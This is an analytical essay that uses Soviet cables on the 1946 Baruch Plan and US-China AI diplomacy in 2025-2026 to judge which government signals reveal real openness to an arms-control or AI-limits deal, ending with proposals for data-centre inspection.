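Molotov added inspection to the Soviet plan in November for publicity reasons. *Cable No. 198* (Molotov, 1946) explains that the American press was "bombarding" the plan for lacking international control. He suggested a fifth point that would create permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council.

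On 9 November, Stalin (1946) agreed in *Incoming Cable No. 2030* but distinguished between two kinds of inspection. He wrote that inspection of a ban on atomic weapons "can and should be constant", but that inspection of cuts in ordinary armaments should end once countries had made the cuts, because after that it was "not to our advantage". He also preferred to attach the Americans' wording on inspection to the Soviet proposal, so that Moscow could present the result as a joint proposal.

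They then hid the distinction. Molotov worried that critics would seize on the fact that the arms inspections were temporary, so in *Cable Nos. 423-424* (1946) he proposed leaving this out of the public text. He wrote that they could bring it up later, since "we are not tying our hands in this regard". Stalin's full reply, in *Incoming Cable No. 2151* (1946), was "I agree." Molotov's cable clearly describes what Fearon calls cheap talk.

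The most important public concession came on 4 December, when Molotov told a UN committee that no country could use its veto to block inspectors once a control system existed. Papers Past's *Russia Makes Concession on Disarmament* records that the British delegate welcomed this as important. Three days earlier, in *Cable Nos. 512-515* (1946), Molotov had told Stalin that the concession was acceptable because Moscow could still refuse to sign anything it disliked while governments were drafting a convention. It would have to obey the rules only after signing, "if such a convention becomes a fact at all".

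Molotov's concession also left out what Baruch cared about most, the punishment of violators. The text that Gromyko (1946) forwarded to Moscow that month, in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, required the great powers not to use the veto to protect a violator from punishment, but Molotov had spoken only about the work of inspection. By 8 December, Vyshinsky was insisting that the Security Council would write the inspectors' rules, and he seemed to the Australians to be under instructions to concede nothing. In another cable, the Australian Delegation, United Nations, complained that Australia's allies were increasingly willing to accept "ambiguous and plausible compromises".

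Moscow was reluctant to disclose even ordinary military information. A UN committee had decided that governments should report the troops they had at home by 1 January 1947. Molotov wanted an amendment to delay this until the Security Council took up proposals for general disarmament. Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2209*, advised against the amendment because it was "too transparent" and would fail, but he did not object to its purpose.

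However, one of the cables makes it a little more likely that Stalin would have tolerated some form of inspection in return for the destruction of the American bombs. He told Molotov in a secret message, where he had no foreign audience to impress, that atomic inspection should be permanent. He was frank in the same message about wanting to end arms inspections early, so he could easily have added that he did not mean to accept atomic inspections either.

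But a private statement may not be sincere. Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will*, a study of Stalin's correspondence with his ministers, thinks Stalin may have hidden his real purpose from Molotov during talks in 1945 to make him a more single-minded negotiator. Accepting inspection in principle also committed Stalin to nothing until there was a treaty. Holloway thinks Stalin and Molotov could take such care over the Soviet position without wanting an agreement, which is the most natural reading given Stalin's commitment to building the bomb.

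Moscow therefore sent hardly any of the signals in the table. It accepted inspectors only in principle, disclosed no atomic sites and did not pause its bomb programme. Molotov had some room to bargain. Stalin told him once to act as he saw fit, and another time that he need not insist on a change to the American draft. But he used this freedom to bargain over the wording of a general disarmament resolution, which the committee adopted unanimously on 14 December. Less than three weeks later, the Soviet Union abstained on the Baruch Plan.

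Stalin also took no visible political risk at home, and it would have been hard for him to do so. Tying one's hands, in Fearon's sense, requires someone at home who can punish a broken promise, and nobody in the Soviet Union could punish Stalin. A dictator who wants to be believed has to rely more on acts that are sacrifices in themselves.

### Ambassador Smith's request

The American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, tried to find out more directly what Stalin wanted. On 18 November 1946, after returning from Washington, he called on Vladimir Dekanozov, a deputy foreign minister. Smith said he had met Truman twice and knew the president's views on atomic control. He wanted to explain them to Stalin and take Stalin's views back to Truman, who attached great importance to the question. Dekanozov passed on the request two days later in *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin* (1946).

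This was the sort of private approach that Bidgood and Revill recommend, unlike the speeches in New York. The published collection of Soviet cables contains no reply from Stalin, although he was answering Molotov's questions about the UN debate within a day or two at the time. But Smith was content to wait until Stalin came back from holiday, and Stalin may have given Dekanozov an unrecorded answer.

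It is also unclear what Smith had to offer. Dekanozov's cable mentions Truman's views but no new terms. If Smith was going to explain the Baruch Plan again, a lack of interest from Stalin would have shown only that he still disliked a plan he already knew.

### Why silence before an offer shows little

A state may hide its willingness to make a deal because showing it would weaken its bargaining position. Trager explains in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* that an offer of compromise can lead an adversary to think the state would concede even more. In Trager's models, states make such offers only when they think the adversary is unlikely to accept their full demands. A government that hopes to get everything it wants may therefore keep quiet about the smaller deal it would accept.

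In September 1945, Byrnes suggested a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years. Pechatnov quotes Molotov's advice to Stalin that they should support the idea "while not revealing excessive zeal", provided the Americans made concessions in the Balkans. Stalin replied that Byrnes wanted to distract them from Japan and gain an equal say in Europe, and that they should insist on a pact against Japan first. A few days later, as the wider talks stalled, he ordered "complete adamancy" even if the Americans made concessions, since those might be bait.

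Byrnes could not have told whether Molotov was interested or Stalin had refused, because either would have looked like hard bargaining. The incident shows that a cool public reply is weak evidence of what a government would accept, though it concerned Germany and does not show that Stalin was hiding any interest in atomic control. A private offer in which both sides act together makes it easier to tell what a rival would accept, since neither has to reveal a concession without getting something in return.

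The example with invented numbers also treats openness as a fixed trait, when a rival's willingness may depend on the offer. Stalin could have been willing to accept a deal that required less of him than the Baruch Plan, with its inspectors and American timetable. His refusal in 1946 is good evidence about that plan but poor evidence about other offers, such as the standstill on hydrogen bomb tests that nobody proposed to Moscow in 1952. A government should estimate a separate chance of agreement for each deal it might propose.

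Even a rival that is open to a deal has little reason to give anything up before it receives an offer. Suppose that 10 per cent of open rivals would act unprompted, along with 2 per cent of closed ones. If a government starts with a 20 per cent estimate that its rival is open, and the rival does nothing, the estimate should fall only to about 19 per cent. Now suppose the government privately makes a serious offer, and that 90 per cent of open rivals would respond by bargaining seriously, compared with 50 per cent of closed ones. If the rival does not respond, the estimate should fall from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. A government can thus learn a good deal from a failed offer, as long as an open rival could have accepted the terms.

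## Signals from Washington and Beijing in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and AI came up each time. These meetings gave each government several chances to show the other whether it would accept limits on advanced AI. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Neither has clearly sent a costly signal that it would.

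| Date | Act | Government | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2025 | Approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China | United States | Costly, but probably a signal about trade |
| From December 2025 | Holding back purchases of those chips | China | Costly, but weak evidence against openness |
| May 2026 | Agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI | Both | Cheap talk |
| July | Founding an international AI organisation in Shanghai | China | Cheap talk |
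| September | Warning that AI could get out of control and issuing a safety framework | China | Cheap talk |
| September | Agreeing on a channel for AI incidents | Both | Cheap talk until somebody uses it |
| Early November | Saying that guardrails are acceptable | United States | Cheap talk |
| 9 November | Staying out of the Paris Call | Both | Very weak evidence against openness |
| 19 November | Opposing robust regulation | United States | Evidence against openness |
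| 19 November | Bringing a new chip rule into effect | United States | Costly, but weak evidence against openness |
| 19 November | Agreeing that humans must take part in military decisions | Both, by the American account | Cheap talk |

### Three summits and a dialogue

Many observers expected AI and chips to be main subjects of the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Trump's account suggested the leaders had discussed little about them beyond shared safety standards. His trade representative said nobody had discussed chip export controls.

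On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already mentioned the idea, but CSIS noted that Washington had issued no similar statement. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed.

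The two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement. During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to talk again in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. This time both governments published the agreement, in nearly identical words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

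The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In both texts, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits on AI that would far exceed human ability.

Matching texts are an improvement on May because they had to be negotiated. But a channel for incidents is easy to promise. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government could join and never report anything. Using the channel to admit that one of its country's models had caused a serious incident would be a credible signal, because it would embarrass a national company and show a rival where the company's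 safeguards had failed.

In a speech on 10 November, ahead of the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

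The official Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. The account does not mention a military agreement, the dialogue or the incident channel. The two versions are compatible, but China will find it easier to drop a promise it has not repeated in its own words. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check whether a person or a machine had decided to launch an attack.

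Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks has advantages, because trade negotiators meet often and a cabinet secretary leads the American side, but it also exposes the dialogue to quarrels about tariffs. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree* that the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the new Board of Trade, which is to negotiate tariff cuts, leaves advanced chips and AI "outside the room". If so, trade officials are discussing AI safety without being able to bargain over what each side most wants.

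### What China has proposed

China's largest initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Beijing had proposed it in 2025 but did not win formal approval then, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the organization's aims as international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI in a safe and fair direction.

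Founding an organisation takes money and diplomatic effort, but China would have good reasons to do it even if it wanted no limits on its own AI. Caixin Global (2026) sees it as a sign that China wants to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. The organisation's stated aims would not oblige China to disclose a data centre or stop a training run. Founding it is therefore little evidence that China would accept a treaty on advanced AI, although China may sincerely want to give poorer countries access to the technology.

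The organisation is outside the UN system, which is also hard to reconcile with China's claim that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington marked a further shift away from that position. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should have the main role and said that China was also willing to use the bilateral channel (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). China can thus support the UN, its own organisation and talks with Washington at the same time, without accepting a limit in any of them.

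Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI, but they reacted badly when American company leaders called for a slowdown in September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" on 14 September. One of the American leaders, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. The proposal may have looked to Chinese officials like an attempt to keep China behind.

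The next day Guo was more conciliatory. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI "from getting out of control" and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. But he did not ask what a slowdown would require of each side, a question that a government interested in one might have raised.

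Guo also mentioned the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had released on 14 September. It updates a classification of risks and recommends technical and regulatory measures. A government that was bluffing about wanting a treaty could easily issue such recommendations. China does have binding rules that burden companies, such as its 2023 measures on generative AI, which require many providers to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. But those measures largely serve to control what chatbots tell the public, which the government would want with or without a treaty. A rule that held back a leading Chinese company's most capable model because people might lose control of it would be much better evidence that the government is serious about a treaty.

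### Whether Chinese officials mean it

Specialists disagree about China's motives. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society argues that China now has a real incentive to support some agreed practices on misuse, escalation and communication in a crisis. Chinese officials at first treated Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyberattack tools and deny them to China, while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed.

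*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more sceptical. It describes Xi's talk of "constructive strategic stability" as an attempt to prolong the trade truce and win "more time and strategic space". Specialists at Fudan University in Shanghai are, as one might expect, more hopeful than the Washington think tank, and say preventing AI risks is an interest that may transcend the two countries' rivalry.

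Lee and the sceptics at CSIS may both be right, because they are discussing different deals. A country that is behind in AI and afraid of cyberattacks can sincerely want a hotline and rules on misuse while refusing to limit its own development. Lee expects Beijing to pursue guardrails and also to speed up work on AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead. Evidence that China wants protection from American models is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own.

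China's biggest sacrifice in this period was to restrict purchases of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, though not the company's best. Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, and China's leading AI companies wanted the computing power. But CSIS reported in May 2026 that apparently no H200s had been shipped, and in November Bessent was still complaining of a "paucity of orders".

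Lee explains that Chinese officials were arguing over whether buying the chips would deepen dependence on American technology. A government willing to hold back its own companies for the sake of independence shows that it intends to stay in the competition. The choice also affects verification, because the more chips China makes itself, the harder it will be for outsiders to count them.

But this is only weak evidence that China is not open to a treaty. Even if it wanted one, it might refuse to depend on chips that Washington could cut off during the negotiations.

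American officials also have to weigh China's conduct in cyberspace. CSIS describes strong evidence that hackers working for the Chinese state have entered American energy, water and communications networks to prepare for a possible conflict. Three leading American AI developers have reported distillation attacks, in which outsiders use a model's answers to train a cheaper copy, and Washington has accused China of such attacks. This conduct is a good reason to insist on inspection, because it is stronger evidence about whether China would keep a promise than about whether it would sign one. A Chinese official could make much the same argument about the United States, since Trump told reporters after the May summit, "What they do, we do too."

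### How American policy may look from Beijing

In September, when Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). The change may be real, but the remark committed him to nothing because nobody has defined the guardrails.

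On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

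Trump's statement could be a bargaining position, and he has changed his mind about AI before. It is still evidence against American openness to a treaty. Private companies build American AI, so a treaty limiting what they could train would need a binding American law or order, which would ordinarily count as robust regulation. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how Washington planned to keep its side of the bargain.

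A new American rule took effect the same day. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting computing power from overseas data centres, which let them use Nvidia chips without importing them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

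The rule could also cost the United States some sales of American chips. Accepting that cost shows that it is determined to stay ahead, not that it is willing to accept limits. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that China calls such controls attempts to maintain "technological hegemony". The Commerce Department probably strengthened that view by announcing its steps three days before Trump met Xi. Bessent, who led the preparations for the AI dialogue, defended the restrictions after the summit. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

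A Chinese official who remembers the Baruch Plan may fear that Washington plans to widen its lead and then propose a freeze. The rule could also push China towards a deal by making it less confident of catching up. Ferguson argues roughly this, but China's response to the H200 suggests that its leaders would rather build their own chips.

The rule is nevertheless weak evidence about what Washington would accept. American governments of both parties have restricted chip sales to China, and a government that planned to propose a treaty might restrict them to gain leverage. For example, using invented numbers, a Chinese official might think there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington is open to limits. If 80 per cent of American governments that were open to limits would issue such a rule, and 95 per cent of those that were not, the official's estimate should fall only to about 17 per cent.

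Approving the H200 sales pointed in the opposite direction. Trump gave up part of an advantage, and the decision shocked many people, according to CSIS. Beijing might have seen it as a conciliatory step. But an administration with no interest in an AI treaty could have approved the sales just as readily, to help Nvidia and to keep Chinese companies using American technology. Chinese officials apparently worried about the second motive. Beijing held back, much as Washington did in the Cold War cases Larson studied.

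### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

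The absence of the United States and China from the French initiative is almost no evidence of whether they would make a deal with each other. They had already agreed in September to warn each other about incidents, and each may have disliked joining a French-led effort with so few members. Signing would have required little, though, so a government trying hard to sound cooperative would probably have signed.

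Their positions at the United Nations differ more clearly. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The General Assembly's September 2026 meeting coincided with Xi's state visit to Washington, which produced the new AI channel. China's message that week, reported in China Daily's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026), was compatible with almost any policy, and neither government was negotiating limits in New York.

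At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He told the Security Council the next day that this meant common baselines for the most advanced AI and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

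The Chinese state news agency covered the Barbados speech without quoting any reaction from Beijing. China already says that the UN should lead, so supporting the framework in general would require little of it. China would reveal more by accepting the one-year deadline and saying which of its own data centres or models independent experts could examine. Even general support from the United States would be some evidence of a change, because it would contradict what Trump had said in Shenzhen four days before the call.

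### The signals that would tell most

Public accounts of the three summits mention no proposal by either leader to limit AI development. Neither side has had a serious offer to answer, so the lack of costly signals so far is only weak evidence that a deal is impossible. Some signals would still be much more valuable than another statement about human control.

The strongest signal would be an agreement to inspect data centres. The two governments could begin with a single large site in each country, much as Allen Dulles suggested in 1952 that each side open one factory. Inspectors might count the chips and measure electricity use without seeing a model's weights or the company's code. A government that was bluffing could offer a site that did only routine work, so each side should be able to choose from a list drawn up by the other. China might still refuse because a count would reveal how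 few advanced chips it had, and American companies might fear theft.

A joint test of inspection equipment would be easier to accept than a real inspection. American and Chinese engineers could try the equipment on ordinary computers that held nothing secret, much as American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions in 1988. The test would be weaker evidence than a real inspection that the two governments wanted a treaty, but stronger evidence than a speech, because the equipment would be largely useless without a treaty.

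Either side could also appoint officials with authority to negotiate limits. Bessent is senior enough to be taken seriously, but the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and he and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, have differed publicly over them. So Chinese negotiators cannot be sure that Bessent could deliver a concession on chips. It is similarly unclear to Americans whether the Chinese trade officials whose talks included AI could commit Chinese laboratories to anything. A published mandate to discuss limits on training or computing power would help, even though a leader could later disown the result.

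With such a mandate, negotiators could propose an exchange and settle who had to go first. Washington might offer to license chips for data centres that served Chinese companies if those sites accepted monitoring. Washington would then give up some of its lead in return for Beijing giving up some secrecy. If Beijing refused, Washington still wouldn't know whether it objected to limits or to relying on American chips. Washington would learn more by also offering to accept monitoring of some American data centres on the same terms.
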